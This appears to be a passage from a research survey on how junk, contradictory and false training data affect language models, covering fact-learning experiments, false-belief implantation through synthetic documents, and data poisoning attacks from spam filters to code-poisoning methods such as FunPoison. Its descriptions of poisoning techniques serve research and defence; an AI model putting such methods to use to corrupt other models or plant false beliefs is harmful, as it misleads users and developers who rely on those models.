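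The table gives the results for Llama 3 8B on ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, when the researchers asked it to reason step by step. It scored 77.2% without training on posts.

| Share of junk | Junk defined by engagement | Junk defined by quality |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 72.1% | 76.6% |
| 20% | 71.2% | 77.6% |
| 50% | 69.3% | 77.3% |
| 80% | 64.1% | 77.6% |
| 100% | 57.2% | 67.7% |

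The model became steadily worse as the share of short, popular posts rose. With low-quality posts, its score didn't fall until the training text was entirely junk. Even the comparison posts in the engagement test lowered its score by five points, so some of the harm came from training on tweets of any kind. The short, popular posts harmed the three other models less, lowering their scores by four to seven points compared with the same models trained on the comparison posts.

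Xing and colleagues found that most wrong answers came from skipped reasoning. The model trained on engagement junk gave no reasoning before the answer in 84% of its failures. Part of the cause may be that short posts teach a model to reply briefly, since length alone reduced accuracy by ten points. Popularity alone reduced it by nearly 17, so brevity cannot be the whole explanation. The researchers did not establish why popular posts cause harm.

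These failures differ from learning false facts, because a model that skips the steps of a problem may give a wrong answer even though it retains the relevant scientific knowledge. When a stronger model repeatedly pointed out the errors, the damaged model returned to roughly its original rate of skipped reasoning. When it criticized its own answers instead, its error rate rose.

The damage was hard to reverse completely. The researchers fine-tuned the model on up to 50,000 instruction examples, containing almost five times as many tokens as the junk. Its best score on ARC-Challenge was still 17 points below the original. They also tried further training on clean web text, but used at most 2.4 million tokens, which is very little for pretraining.

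The learning rate also made a large difference. Xing and colleagues measured long-context ability with RULER, which tests how well models find and combine information in long texts. At their usual rate, the model trained on junk scored 71.0 and the one trained on comparison posts scored 89.7. At a rate ten times lower, the scores were 87.6 and 91.9. At a rate ten times higher, they fell to 11.6 and 40.3. The models also learned less from the posts at the lower rate.

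The experiment therefore shows that a small amount of text can harm a finished model when it makes up all of a late training stage. This is not evidence that the same posts would do comparable damage among trillions of other tokens. The result was nearly unchanged at 20% junk, which suggests that mixing in other text protects the model considerably.

### Useless facts that look like useful ones

Useless facts may do more harm than gibberish during pretraining. In *Physics of Language Models*, Allen-Zhu and Li (2024) measured how many facts a model can store by training models from scratch on generated biographies of imaginary people. Each biography contained six details, such as a birthday, a university and an employer.

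One study measured knowledge in bits. A birthday chosen from 67,200 possible dates, for example, contains about 16 bits. A model that saw each fact 1,000 times, in varied wording, could store about 2 bits per parameter. After only 100 exposures, it stored about 1 bit per parameter.

Another experiment added junk to the training data. Only one eighth of the training tokens described the people whose details the model was supposed to learn. The rest came from biographies of 100 million other people, most of whom appeared no more than once. The junk was as readable as the useful text, and all of it was true in the imaginary world the biographies described. On the real web, it corresponds to facts such as the serial number of a random product.

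The table compares the useful knowledge each model stored with that of a model that had 100 exposures and no junk.

| Other seven eighths of the training text | Exposures to useful facts | Useful knowledge stored |
|---|---|---|
| 100 million other people | 100 | As little as 1/20 |
| 100 million other people | 300 | About 1/3 |
| 100 million other people | 600 | About 2/3 |
| 100 million other people | 1,000 | About 3/4 |
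| 1,000 other people, repeated constantly | 100 | No loss |
| 100 million other people, with a marker on useful text | 100 | About 1/2 |
| 100 million other people, with a marker on useful text | 300 | No loss |

Allen-Zhu and Li conclude that the junk slowed the learning of useful facts. Each useful fact still appeared 100 times, so a shortage of clean text doesn't explain the loss of up to a factor of 20. The junk didn't fill the model's memory either, because the model learned almost nothing about people who appeared in its training data at most once.

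The contrast with random tokens fits the account of separate contexts. Gibberish is recognisable after a few tokens, so a model can treat it separately. A junk biography uses the same sentences as a useful one, so a model can distinguish them only by the name. The marker, a special token at the start of every useful biography, let the model separate the two again and removed much of the damage. For real training data, Allen-Zhu and Li suggest putting the website's domain name before each document. Models could then learn which sites contain facts worth remembering, without anyone labelling the sites.

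The results also help explain why Mohri and Duchi found that large models could benefit from unfiltered text given enough computing power. More exposure made up for most of the harm, but the run with 1,000 exposures and junk took 80 times as long as the run with 100 exposures and no junk, and it still stored less useful knowledge.

Facts that appear thousands of times on the web should therefore be less likely to be lost than rare ones. A model might retain the capital of France but lose the details of a minor historical figure. Allen-Zhu and Li measured stored knowledge and did not test what a model outputs when a fact is missing. If the model guesses, as Kalai and colleagues expect under current tests, readable junk could increase hallucination even if it contains no false statements.

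### Preparing a model for noise

Guo and colleagues tried to make models more resistant to noise before the models saw any. Before pretraining, they briefly trained the models on sequences generated by 1,000 small neural networks with random, untrained parameters. The sequences look like gibberish, but each token depends on earlier ones, which gives the model long-range patterns to learn.

This preparatory stage used 65 million tokens for the billion-parameter model. When 15% of the later training text was noise, the prepared model needed 49% less pretraining to reach the same loss as an unprepared model. Its LAMBADA perplexity was 94, compared with 160 for the unprepared model.

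Part of this gain is unrelated to noise, because the extra stage also helped on clean text. In the 160-million-parameter model, 50% noise raised the loss by 0.191 without preparation and by 0.158 with it. About five sixths of the damage remained, even though the prepared model did better at every noise level.

To find the cause, the researchers measured how much the model relied on earlier noise tokens when it processed later ones. In unprepared models, this reliance grew during training, as if they were searching for patterns in the noise. Prepared models relied on earlier noise more than unprepared models at first, but less within 2,000 steps. Preparing models with purely random tokens had little effect, as did preparing them with sequences that copied only the frequencies of single tokens, pairs and triples. This suggests that longer patterns were responsible.

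Guo and colleagues also tested the method on damage closer to malformed text. They shuffled tokens within short stretches of a document, or overwrote runs of 5 to 20 tokens with random ones. The method lowered the loss in both cases, and helped most with shuffled text. It also lowered the loss on natural web pages from FineWeb, by more on the noisier third than on the cleaner third.

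## Which answer a model learns from contradictory or false facts

When training texts disagree about a fact, the simplest expectation is that a model gives each answer a probability close to its share of the texts. If 70% of the texts give one answer and 30% give another, the model would give those answers probabilities of about 0.7 and 0.3. Researchers call this frequency matching. They need it as a baseline because a model favours the truth only if it gives the true answer a higher probability than that answer's share of the texts.

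### Frequency matching

The expectation follows from the training objective. Suppose that a share p of the texts on some question give the true answer and the rest give one false answer. If the model gives the true answer a probability of q, its average loss on the answer is

loss = −p × ln q − (1 − p) × ln(1 − q)

The loss is lowest when q equals p. If p is 0.5, a model that gives the true answer a probability of 0.5 has a loss of 0.69. Raising that probability to 0.9 would increase the loss to 1.20, because the model would predict the false texts very badly. The calculation does not depend on which answer is true.

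Suppose 1,000 training texts name a city as the capital of France, and 500 of them name Paris. The other 500 could all name Marseille, or name ten different cities 50 times each. The table shows what a model would learn from frequency alone in these two cases, and in a third where only 100 texts name Paris.

| Training texts | Probability of "Paris" | Probability of each false answer | Share of "Paris" against one false answer |
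|---|---|---|---|
| 500 Paris, 500 Marseille | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 500 Paris, 50 for each of ten other cities | 50% | 5% | 91% |
| 100 Paris, 90 for each of ten other cities | 10% | 9% | 53% |

Many studies use a pairwise test, which compares the true answer with a single false one and counts a success if the true answer is more probable. With ten false cities, Paris wins every such comparison, even when 90% of the texts are wrong. It wins because the probability of a false answer is split among ten cities, each less probable than Paris, and not because the model prefers the truth in any of these cases.

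The split still affects what a user sees. In both cases with ten false cities, software that always outputs the most probable answer would output Paris. If it instead sampled answers according to their probabilities, it would give a wrong city half the time in one case and 90% of the time in the other.

*Tracing Multilingual Factual Knowledge Acquisition in Pretraining* (2025) found that how often a fact appears in an ordinary pretraining corpus strongly predicts whether the model can recall it. This relationship appears early in training and grows stronger. The study did not compare true claims with competing false ones, so testing whether frequency determines which one a model learns requires a corpus with known contradictions.

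### Random errors and errors that follow a rule

*Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training* (Krestnikov, 2026) uses such a corpus, built from mathematics problems that each appear once with a correct solution and once with a wrong one. For 3 × (2x + 5) − 4x, the correct answer is 2x + 15. In one version of the corpus, the errors are random, so the wrong solution might end in 2x + 11. In another, they follow a consistent false rule, such as multiplying only the first term inside the brackets, which gives 2x + 5.

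Krestnikov avoided the flaw in pairwise tests by adding up the probabilities of every wrong answer the error-generating program could produce. If the model only matches frequencies, the correct answer has exactly 50% of the combined probability of the correct and wrong answers. The table compares this measure with two pairwise ones for an 86-million-parameter model trained from scratch on random errors.

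| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Correct answer's share against all possible wrong answers | 59.0% |
| Correct answer's share against the one wrong answer in the corpus | 77.6% |
| Problems on which the correct answer is more probable than that wrong answer | 87.4% |

The model favours correct answers over random errors by only nine percentage points. The pairwise measures exaggerate this advantage three- to fourfold. On another corpus, where each problem appears once, with either a right or a wrong solution, the share of correct answers was 59.4%.

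The correct answer lost its advantage when the errors followed one rule. Its share ranged from 43.5% to 48.8% in models with 3.5 million to 86 million parameters, with the largest model at 48.8%. These figures do not mean that the models preferred the false rule, because the false solutions were slightly shorter, and a shorter string tends to get a higher probability since fewer token probabilities are multiplied together. Among solutions of equal length, the correct answer's share was between 46.7% and 49.3%.

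When the errors were random, the smaller models assigned less than half of the probability to correct answers (18.6% at 3.5 million parameters and 44.1% at 26 million), probably because they had not learned the arithmetic. In a related test without any errors in the training data, a 3.5-million-parameter model assigned only 64.1% of the probability to the correct answer, compared with 99.7% for the 86-million-parameter model. A low share can therefore reflect a lack of skill, and only a share above 50% is clear evidence of a preference.

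Krestnikov also had the models solve problems by always choosing the most probable next token. The 86-million-parameter model solved 52.8% of them after training on random errors and 35.5% after training on consistent ones, although half the solutions in each corpus were wrong. As in the example with ten cities, random errors may have done less harm simply because no single wrong answer was probable enough to be chosen.

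### Why predictable errors do more damage

The original explanation, which the paper's title still reflects, was compression. Correct mathematics is a compact set of rules, whereas random errors must be memorised one at a time, so a model that learns compact patterns most easily should favour the truth. If so, it should favour the truth more strongly when the competing false system is more complicated.

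Krestnikov tested that prediction in two ways and withdrew it. One experiment increased the number of false rules from one to ten, with a rule picked at random for each problem. The correct answer's share against all the false answers fell from 47.8% to 38.7%, even though it won more pairwise comparisons, 79.1% with two rules and 90.1% with ten.

The other experiment used a single false rule that needed between one and 64 stored numbers. Across that range, in the 86-million-parameter model, the correct answer's share against the one false answer in the corpus rose from 55.6% to 71.8%, while its share against all possible false answers fell from 55.6% to 51.3%. In both experiments, the apparent gain came from the model's inability to predict which false answer would appear. The simplest rule was an exception to the main finding because the correct answer's share stayed above 50%, and Krestnikov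 does not know why.

A later experiment tested predictability directly. Each wrong answer to a multiplication problem in the corpus was the correct product plus one of ten fixed offsets. One digit of the problem determined the offset, so a model could learn to predict the error. The table gives the correct answer's share against the same set of possible wrong answers in every row except the second, which has only one possible wrong answer.

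| How the corpus chose its wrong answers | 418 million parameters | 474 million | 1.12 billion | 2.16 billion | 3.08 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| At random | 56.8% | 54.9% | 55.5% | 54.5% | 56.6% |
| By one rule for all problems | 50.2% | 49.9% | 49.5% | 50.7% | 49.3% |
| By one digit of the problem | 44.7% | 43.4% | 43.8% | 43.1% | 43.7% |
| No wrong answers | 97.9% | 97.2% | 98.1% | 96.4% | 99.0% |

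When the choice depended on two or three digits, which the models learned less well, the share was between 47.6% and 49.2%. When it followed a fixed formula that no model managed to learn, the share was between 53.2% and 56.1%, about the same as for random errors. A rule behind the errors therefore made a difference only if the model could learn to predict them.

The 43% to 45% in the third row does not show that these models favored the false system. In the 474-million-parameter model, the correct answer still received 65.1% of the probability when compared only with the wrong answer that the digit selected. The averages suggest that this model gave very roughly 43% to the correct answer, 24% to the selected wrong answer and the remaining third to other wrong answers. This would fit a model that had partly learned the rule and whose arithmetic was less certain. The saved results contain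 only ratios, so Krestnikov cannot separate these explanations.

All these models are small by commercial standards and learned from artificial mathematics. A test on Wikipedia text gave a similar result for consistent errors. Models trained on a corpus with names replaced according to one fixed mapping chose the true paragraph over the false one in 45.9% to 48.7% of pairs, where 50% means no preference. The pairwise test is fair here because each paragraph had only one false version.

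### Overwriting facts that a model already knows

Krestnikov's models started with no knowledge, but Churina and colleagues used Qwen2.5 models that were already trained, with 0.5 billion to 7 billion parameters. They continued pretraining on true and false versions of 52 well-known facts, for example that the fastest animal is the cheetah (true) or the tiger (false). Each version appeared in several styles, including encyclopaedia entries, news reports and forum posts. Training lasted about 12,000 steps of four texts each, or roughly 900 texts per fact.

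| Share of false statements | Outputs that gave the false answer |
|---|---|
| 10% | 5–9% |
| 50% | 27–33% |
| 90% or 100% | More than 55%, and about 64% in the 7-billion-parameter model |

The paper's abstract gives the figure of more than 55% for all shares from 50% upwards, but in the results only shares of 90% and 100% reached it.

Frequency matching accounts for much of this pattern. In the 3-billion-parameter model trained on 10% false statements, 64% of the answers were correct, 8% were false and 28% were ambiguous, matching neither the true nor the false version. Excluding the ambiguous answers, 11% were false, close to the 10% in the training text. When all the statements in the new text were false, the models still answered some questions correctly, presumably because of what they had learned in their original pretraining.

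The rate of ambiguous answers typically stayed between 25% and 35%, whatever the share of false statements. Churina and colleagues use this stable rate as part of their evidence that one belief replaces another. This evidence is weaker than it looks because a model that gave both answers equal probability would still output one of them, and because the ambiguous category also includes answers in the wrong format.

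The probabilities are better evidence of replacement. When the 3-billion-parameter model was trained only on false statements, the average gap between the two answers in its last layer corresponded to the false answer being about 1,500 times more probable than the true one. When 50% of the statements were false, the false answer was about 4.5 times more probable, and when 10% were false, the true answer was 20 to 55 times more probable. The effect varied widely between facts. Common, concrete facts shifted most, while specialised or dated ones were more stable, and the same questions tended to be vulnerable in models of different sizes.

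Preferences stayed level for long stretches of training and then switched quickly. With only false statements, a visible shift came after about 1,000 steps, when the model had seen an average of nearly 80 texts per fact. Part of the abruptness comes from the measure, which records only which answer is more probable, so a gradual move from 49% to 51% looks like a sudden switch.

The false answers also affected the models' explanations. Early in training, a 7-billion-parameter model that had learned a false atomic number for helium explained that helium has four protons. When the researchers asked about the same facts in Russian, the models again gave fewer correct answers, but more of the errors were ambiguous and fewer matched the false English text.

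The most important limit is that the corpus contained only statements about these facts, so at a share of 50%, half of all the training text was false. The experiment therefore shows how the balance between true and false statements about a fact affects the model's answer, but not how many false documents would change that answer in ordinary pretraining.

### Where the false answer appears inside the model

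A language model processes text through a series of layers and produces its output from the last one. A method called the logit lens applies the output step to an earlier layer to show which answer the model would give at that point. Churina and colleagues used it on the 3-billion-parameter model, which has 36 layers. When at least half of the statements were false, the change occurred mostly in layers 25 to 36.

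On the question about the fastest animal, the poisoned model still ranked the cheetah above the tiger at layer 24, two thirds of the way through the network. The tiger overtook the cheetah around layer 28 and was far ahead by the last layer. The pattern was different for other facts. On a question whose correct answer was the zebra, for example, the false answer, the okapi, took the lead as early as layer 9.

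The researchers then tried to repair the answers by copying the internal state of an unpoisoned model into the poisoned one as it read the last token of the question. This restored the correct preference in up to 56.8% of the affected cases, and worked best in the late layers. Strongly established false answers were harder to reverse. The method partly favors late layers, because a late replacement leaves fewer layers where the poisoned parameters can affect the answer. The repair also requires a clean copy of the model, so it helps locate the damage but is not a practical way to fix it.

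*Where Knowledge Collides* (Pham, Borkakoty and Hou, 2026) found a similar location using a different experimental design. The researchers continued pretraining four models on short biographies of 2,000 invented people. Half of these people had two biographies that disagreed on one detail, such as which university the person attended. A comparison model was trained on only one biography of each person.

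The researchers measured entropy, which is low when a model concentrates its probability on one next token and higher when it spreads the probability over several. In both versions of GPT-2 XL, entropy fell until layer 40 of 48. After that, it kept falling towards zero in the comparison version but rose in the version trained on contradictions. The other three models, which differed in size and design, showed the same pattern.

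This is direct evidence that evenly matched contradictions leave a model divided between the answers. The claim that false statements replace beliefs without creating uncertainty therefore fits cases where false statements dominate, but not cases where the answers are evenly balanced.

Results on invented people may overstate how precisely researchers can locate a conflict inside a model. Pham and colleagues copied activity from the comparison model into one layer of GPT-2 XL, which changed the answer for 21% of the invented people but only 9% of the real-world facts. They also found more components devoted to a single competing fact for invented people than for real-world facts.

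### A false fact with a consistent story around it

In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) studied falsehoods that nothing in the new training text contradicts. For each of 24 false claims, they trained a separate copy of Llama 3.3 70B, a much larger model, on 40,000 AI-written documents supporting the claim, mixed with an equal number of ordinary web pages. One claim was that bakers usually bake cakes at 450°F, when the normal temperature is about 350°F.

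The model could apply the false temperature as well as repeat it. It used the temperature when it wrote software for a smart oven, and the claim affected its estimates of a bakery's maintenance costs. The researchers also told models that their training had included something false and asked them to reason from first principles, but this only slightly reduced the number of false answers.

The result depended on how plausible the claim was. Models trained on the claim that gravity follows an inverse cube law used the law to solve physics problems, but could identify it as false when asked to criticise a text that stated it. Across the 24 claims, the probability that the model gave the false option before training explained about 60% of the variation in success. Pretraining therefore offers some protection against claims that conflict with much of what a model has learned.

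*Knowingly Wrong* (2026) found that training on false facts caused the most harmful behaviour in models that still represented the true fact internally.

False answers usually began to appear after 2,000 to 10,000 documents, far more than the 80 or so texts per fact in Churina and colleagues' experiment. The two figures are not directly comparable because the larger model had to apply the claim in open-ended answers, half of its training text was unrelated, and the researchers trained only a small set of added parameters.

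Slocum and colleagues also found that consistency between documents and clear support for the claim had large effects, while realism mattered much less. As in the mathematics experiments, a model learns a falsehood best when every example supports the same answer.

### Whether models discount unreliable sources

A model could do better than frequency matching if it learned that some kinds of text are usually right. The training objective allows this because a source or style that appears before a claim can help the model predict it.

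Li, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *Formality is Favored*, fine-tuned Llama 2 7B on biographies of 1,000 invented people. Each person had two conflicting sets of details, written in different styles and repeated equally often. The table shows how often the model gave the higher probability to the version in the first style. Since each fact had only two versions, 50% means no preference.

| Styles | Preference for the first |
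|---|---|
| Newspaper or novel | 63.9% |
| Scientific report or novel | 61.8% |
| Newspaper or social media | 60.7% |
| Correct or poor spelling | 59.5% |
| Newspaper or scientific report | 50.3% |

The models preferred the newspaper answer to the novel answer for 80.1% of birth dates but only 55.0% of employers. In a test with Pythia models, the preference for newspapers over social media grew with model size.

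The researchers propose that models learn which features go with claims that other texts confirm. To test this, they attached the names of made-up newspapers from two groups to biographies, and added texts without a source about some of the people. They then checked which group's claims the model preferred about people who had no added texts. The model showed no preference when the added texts had supported both groups equally, but it preferred one group's claims when those texts had agreed with that group more often.

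The same method could reverse a preference from pretraining. The model favoured novels after fine-tuning on data where texts supporting the novel-style version outnumbered those supporting the newspaper version nine to one. It had learned to favour agreement with the majority, which indicates reliability only where the majority is right.

*Taken out of context* (2023) describes a related experiment in which two invented news sources gave conflicting information about fictional chatbots. Other training examples matched one source in 50%, 75%, 90% or 100% of cases. Models learned to give the answer from the source that matched more often.

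Krasheninnikov, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2023), in *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources*, tested whether such experience changes how a model learns from later text. They fine-tuned a 2.8-billion-parameter model on statements that linked made-up names to famous people. They marked each statement with a meaningless string of letters, always using one string for statements that agreed with the questions and answers in the training data and another for statements that disagreed.

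In a later stage of fine-tuning, the model was trained on new statements, each with one of the two markers, and had no questions to check them against. It learned more from the statements with the reliable marker. The effect was small, first became noticeable at about one billion parameters, and grew with model size. In one test, however, the model did better on statements with an unfamiliar marker than on those with the reliable one, and the researchers could not explain why. During the first stage, statements with the unreliable marker slightly lowered accuracy, so the model had learned something from them too.

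Allen-Zhu and Li suggested that adding domain names to documents would help models learn which sites are rich in knowledge. Later pretraining experiments confirm that web addresses help, but not necessarily for that reason. In *URLs Help, Topics Guide* (2025), a model trained on 60 billion tokens with each document's address matched one trained on 100 billion without addresses. Adding a quality score for each document did not speed up training. *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training* (2025) suggests that addresses may help by grouping related documents, without indicating which groups are good. Both studies measured general performance and did not test conflicting facts.

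Slocum and colleagues also found that the apparent credibility of a source made little difference. Documents that cited well-known institutions, invented ones or none at all were about equally effective at teaching a model a false claim. This need not contradict the other findings, because the documents all agreed with one another and nothing in the training indicated that any of them were unreliable. The result suggests that the lack of a reputable source does not by itself stop a model from learning a consistent falsehood.

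Models rank sources more clearly when the conflicting claims are in the prompt. *Whose Facts Win?* (2026) tested 13 models and found that they ranked sources by credibility in a consistent order, but repeating a claim from low-credibility sources could overturn that order. *How Training Data Shapes the Use of Parametric and In-Context Knowledge* (2026) found that models learned to balance stored knowledge with information in the prompt when their training documents included repetition and moderate inconsistency, and some facts were much more common than others.

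### When false answers outnumber the true one

The difference between scattered and consistent falsehoods is clearest when most of the text is wrong. Krestnikov trained 86-million-parameter models on one, two or four random errors for each correct solution. The test set differed slightly from the one used for the 59.0% result.

| Wrong solutions per correct one | Share expected from frequency | Correct answer's actual share |
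|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50.0% | 56.3% |
| 2 | 33.3% | 44.9% |
| 4 | 20.0% | 36.1% |

The correct answer became less probable as the errors multiplied, but its probability stayed above its share of the text. By contrast, when the errors were consistent, a 3.5-million-parameter model gave the false answer a higher probability than the correct one on 72% of problems with 60% of the solutions following the false rule, and on 90% with 80% following it.

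False statements that disagree with each other split their probability among several answers. They make a model less certain, and a chatbot that samples its answers will be wrong more often, but no single false answer becomes dominant. When false statements agree, their probabilities add up on one answer. Once they outnumber the true statements, that answer can become the model's normal one, which a user would get every time.

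Frequency matching also implies that a fact is better protected when the training data states it correctly more often. Fifty pages that agree on a false date could outweigh the true date if only 20 pages give it, but they would barely affect a true date that appears on 20,000 pages. Common facts were more vulnerable in the experiment by Churina and colleagues, but this does not conflict with frequency matching, because the new text contained the same share of false statements about every fact.

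A consistent story about one fact mainly changes a model's answers on that subject. To lower accuracy in general, false text would have to cover many subjects or teach a wrong rule that applies to many questions, such as the false multiplication rules.

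## Samples designed to lower accuracy and campaigns that spread them

Researchers have been designing training data to make classifiers less accurate since at least 2004. Their attacks worked well on spam filters and other simple models but much less well on neural networks, which include language models. Activists now publish bad text and code hoping that AI companies will train on it, but apparently no one has measured whether this has made any language model less accurate.

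### Spam filters

A spam filter learns from messages labelled as spam or legitimate, so a spammer can add to its training data by sending spam. Virus Bulletin's *Does Bayesian poisoning exist?* (2006) describes a 2004 experiment in which Stern, Mason and Shepherd added common English words to the spam used to train and test a filter. The filter's precision fell, meaning a larger share of the messages it flagged were legitimate.

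In 2008, Nelson, Barreno and colleagues, in *Exploiting Machine Learning to Subvert Your Spam Filter*, attacked SpamBayes, a filter with more than 700,000 downloads. Apart from a small adjustment for rare words, it scores each word like this:

score = share of spam with the word / (share of spam with the word + share of legitimate mail with the word)

A score near 1 means the word is typical of spam. The attack messages contained tens of thousands of ordinary words. The victim would correctly label these messages as spam, and the filter would then raise the score of every word in them.

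The spam scores of rare words change the most. Suppose a filter has learned from 5,000 spam and 5,000 legitimate messages, and the word "trellis" appears in five of the legitimate ones and no spam. Its spam score is 0. After the filter trains on 101 attack messages containing the word, "trellis" appears in about 2% of spam and 0.1% of legitimate mail, so its score rises to 0.95. If the attack messages also contain a word that appeared in 20% of legitimate messages and 1% of spam, that word's score rises only from 0.05 to 0.13.

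In the experiment, adding 101 attack messages to 10,000 ordinary ones made the filter misjudge so much legitimate mail that most users would have gained nothing from keeping the filter. A list of words from online discussion groups did more damage than an English dictionary because it included slang and common misspellings. The attack was meant to make people turn the filter off, and it hardly changed how the filter treated spam.

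The 1% figure understates the amount of poison because the attack messages were very long. When they made up 2% of the messages, they contained 6.4 to 7 times as many tokens as all the original mail, or more than 85% of the text. The attack was also easy to counter. Nelson and colleagues greatly reduced its effect by testing whether each message made the filter worse before adding it to the training data.

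### A single altered digit

The spam attacker needed to know nothing about a particular victim except the language of their email. Biggio, Nelson and Laskov studied an attacker with much more knowledge in *Poisoning Attacks against Support Vector Machines* (2012). A support vector machine separates two classes of data with a boundary. The training examples nearest the boundary largely determine its position, so one badly placed example can move it.

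The researchers used 100 images to train the model to tell apart two handwritten digits, such as 7 and 1. They took an image of a 7, labelled it 1, and changed its pixels in small steps. At each step, they calculated which change would most increase the model's errors on a separate set of images, and then updated the model. The lower part of the 7 gradually straightened until it looked more like a 1.

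In the runs Biggio and colleagues present, adding this one image raised the error rate from 2–5% to 15–20%. A wrong label alone did much less harm. But the setting favoured the attacker, because the training set was tiny and they assumed that the attacker knew both its contents and the learning method. They call this assumption generally unrealistic and suggest that an attacker could use similar data in place of the actual training set.

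### The two-level problem

This type of attack involves two optimization problems, one inside the other. Lu, Kamath and Yu (2022), in *Indiscriminate Data Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks*, write it in a form equivalent to

choose P to maximise L(V, w\*), where w\* is the w that minimises L(T + P, w)

Here T is the clean training data, P is the poison, w is the model's parameters, and L is the loss. V is a set of clean examples that the attacker uses to estimate how well the model will do. The developer solves the inner problem by training the model on T and P together. The attacker solves the outer problem by choosing the P that makes the trained model do worst on V.

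The difficulty is that P affects the loss on V only through training. To improve a poisoned image, the attacker needs to know how a small change to it would alter the final parameters, and how that would alter the loss:

change in loss per change in P = (change in loss per change in w\*) × (change in w\* per change in P)

The first factor is easy to calculate, and there is a formula for the second in a support vector machine. A neural network has no such simple formula, and its training can end with many different sets of parameters. Testing the effect of each change to the image directly requires retraining the network.

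Lu and colleagues approximated the second factor and used a separate neural network to generate all the poisoned images at once. They added poison equal to 3% of the training set and compared the result with mislabelling the same number of images. They trained the digit models on MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, and the photo models on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten categories. Accuracy is in percent and the drops are in percentage points.

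| Model | Accuracy without poison | Drop from wrong labels | Drop from designed images | Hours to compute them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression, digits | 92.35 | 1.52 | 2.79 | 1.1 |
| Three-layer network, digits | 98.04 | 0.05 | 1.50 | 15 |
| Convolutional network, digits | 99.13 | 0.01 | 1.11 | 75 |
| Convolutional network, photos | 69.44 | 0.45 | 4.29 | 42 |
| ResNet-18, photos | 94.95 | 0.16 | 5.54 | 162 |

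Wrong labels barely affected the neural networks, which fits the finding that language models tolerate scattered random errors fairly well. Images designed to lower accuracy did more harm, but even the largest drop was under six points. An older method took 2,153 hours, or about 90 days, to design poison for the convolutional network trained on digits, and lowered its accuracy by only 0.09 points.

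Older attacks also became weaker as the training set grew, even though the poison stayed at 3% of the data. By contrast, Souly and colleagues could plant a backdoor with about the same number of poisoned documents at every scale they tested.

A follow-up, *Exploring the Limits of Model-Targeted Indiscriminate Data Poisoning Attacks* (2023), calls the effectiveness of existing attacks "underwhelming". In its method, Gradient Canceling, the attacker first chooses the parameters of a bad model and then looks for poisoned data that would make training end at those parameters. The paper also gives a threshold, which can be computed without any training, that largely determines how much poisoned data a given bad model requires.

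Attackers can lower accuracy much more when they can calculate how changes to the data affect the final model through the whole training process. *Optimizing ML Training with Metagradient Descent* (2025) altered 1,000 of 40,000 CIFAR-10 training images (2.5%), and accuracy fell from 92.4% to 78%. A single-layer network trained on the clean images reached 83%, so the poisoned model was less accurate than a far simpler one. Gradient Canceling lowered accuracy by less than one point in the same test. But the training run was short, and the attackers knew every detail of it and had modified the learning algorithm to make their calculation work.

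None of this transfers easily to a large language model. Finding the exact effect of one set of poisoned samples would take a full pretraining run. The attacker would also need to know the developer's corpus, model design and training settings, or have good substitutes for them. Text is also harder to adjust than an image, because an attacker can't improve a sentence by changing its tokens gradually, the way they can change the brightness of a pixel.

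### Code that works but makes poor training data

An attacker can avoid the two-level problem by finding a kind of sample that is harmful and using it everywhere. Xiao, Wang and colleagues (2026) did this in *Train in Vain* to protect collections of computer code. Their method, FunPoison, is for people who publish code for programmers to use but do not want AI companies to fine-tune models on it.

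An earlier method, CoProtector (2022), damages the code itself. It inserts invalid syntax, mixes in pieces of other programs, changes names or reverses the meaning of comments. Most of the altered code no longer compiles, so programmers cannot use it. In Xiao and colleagues' tests, the changes to the code clearly lowered a model's performance only when every sample was damaged. Reversing the comments had no significant effect, whatever share of the samples was altered.

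FunPoison adds short fragments, taken from real programs, that run without affecting the original code's result. All 984 altered test programs compiled and gave the same output as before. Apache Commons Lang, a widely used Java library, still passed all 57,764 of its tests after 191 of its 1,908 functions were altered.

To measure the effect on models, they fine-tuned DeepSeek-Coder-1.3B on 100,000 Java functions, 10% of which contained the fragments. They then gave it 164 programming tasks from the HumanEval-X test and counted a task as solved if the model's first answer passed every check. The table shows the share of tasks solved, including results for two other models and for MBPP, another programming test.

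| Model and test | Before fine-tuning | Clean fine-tuning | Fine-tuning with 10% poison |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Coder-1.3B, HumanEval-X | 31% | 38% | 20% |
| DeepSeek-Coder-1.3B, MBPP | 31% | 41% | 16% |
| CodeLlama-7B, HumanEval-X | 29% | 31% | 23% |
| CodeLlama-7B-Instruct, HumanEval-X | 30% | 38% | 30% |

Three of the four results were worse than without any fine-tuning. The exception was CodeLlama-7B-Instruct, which had already learned to follow instructions and only lost the benefit of fine-tuning. Small differences mean little, because one percentage point on HumanEval-X is fewer than two tasks. For CodeLlama-7B, the loss disappeared when the researchers made its answers more random. At the highest randomness setting they tested, it solved 23% of the tasks both before fine-tuning and after training on the poison.

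A control experiment shows that the position of the fragments matters. The researchers put the same fragments inside branches of code that can never run. When they altered 10% of the functions this way, the model solved 38% of the tasks, the same as after clean fine-tuning. When they altered the whole dataset, it still solved 35%.

A language model is trained on the text of code and does not run it, so the difference in damage between the two versions must come from how they look. One version sets the fragment apart in a branch that never runs, whereas FunPoison puts it among the ordinary lines. Random tokens likewise did little harm in separate passages and much more when scattered through documents. Xiao and colleagues instead attribute the damage to the fragments' place in code that runs.

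The fragments also appeared in the model's own answers. At 10% poison, the researchers counted 785 occurrences of the inserted patterns across 820 answers. Of these occurrences, 755 (96%) were in answers that failed, while about 80% of all answers failed. The researchers acknowledge that this correlation does not prove that the fragments caused the failures, so they ran the control experiment.

FunPoison has several limits as evidence about accuracy degradation attacks:

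- The researchers tested it only on Java and on writing code, so the results do not show whether it would affect a model's factual answers.
- They tested only fine-tuning, and leave open what would happen in pretraining from scratch.
- About a fifth of the functions in the dataset had no safe place for a fragment.
- They do not claim that nobody could remove the fragments.

The biggest obstacle to using the method on the open web is the share of data that must be poisoned. A dataset's owner can alter 10% of it, but nobody controls 10% of the public code that AI companies collect. In a corpus with a trillion tokens of code, 10% would be 100 billion tokens, or about 60 million documents of the length that Souly and colleagues used.

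FunPoison can also succeed without anyone using a damaged model. A company that tested its fine-tuned model would see that it had become worse and go back to the original, gaining nothing from the protected code. Xiao and colleagues recommend that owners disclose the poisoning and give a clean copy to anyone with permission to train on the data. They advise against using FunPoison by default in collaborative open-source projects.

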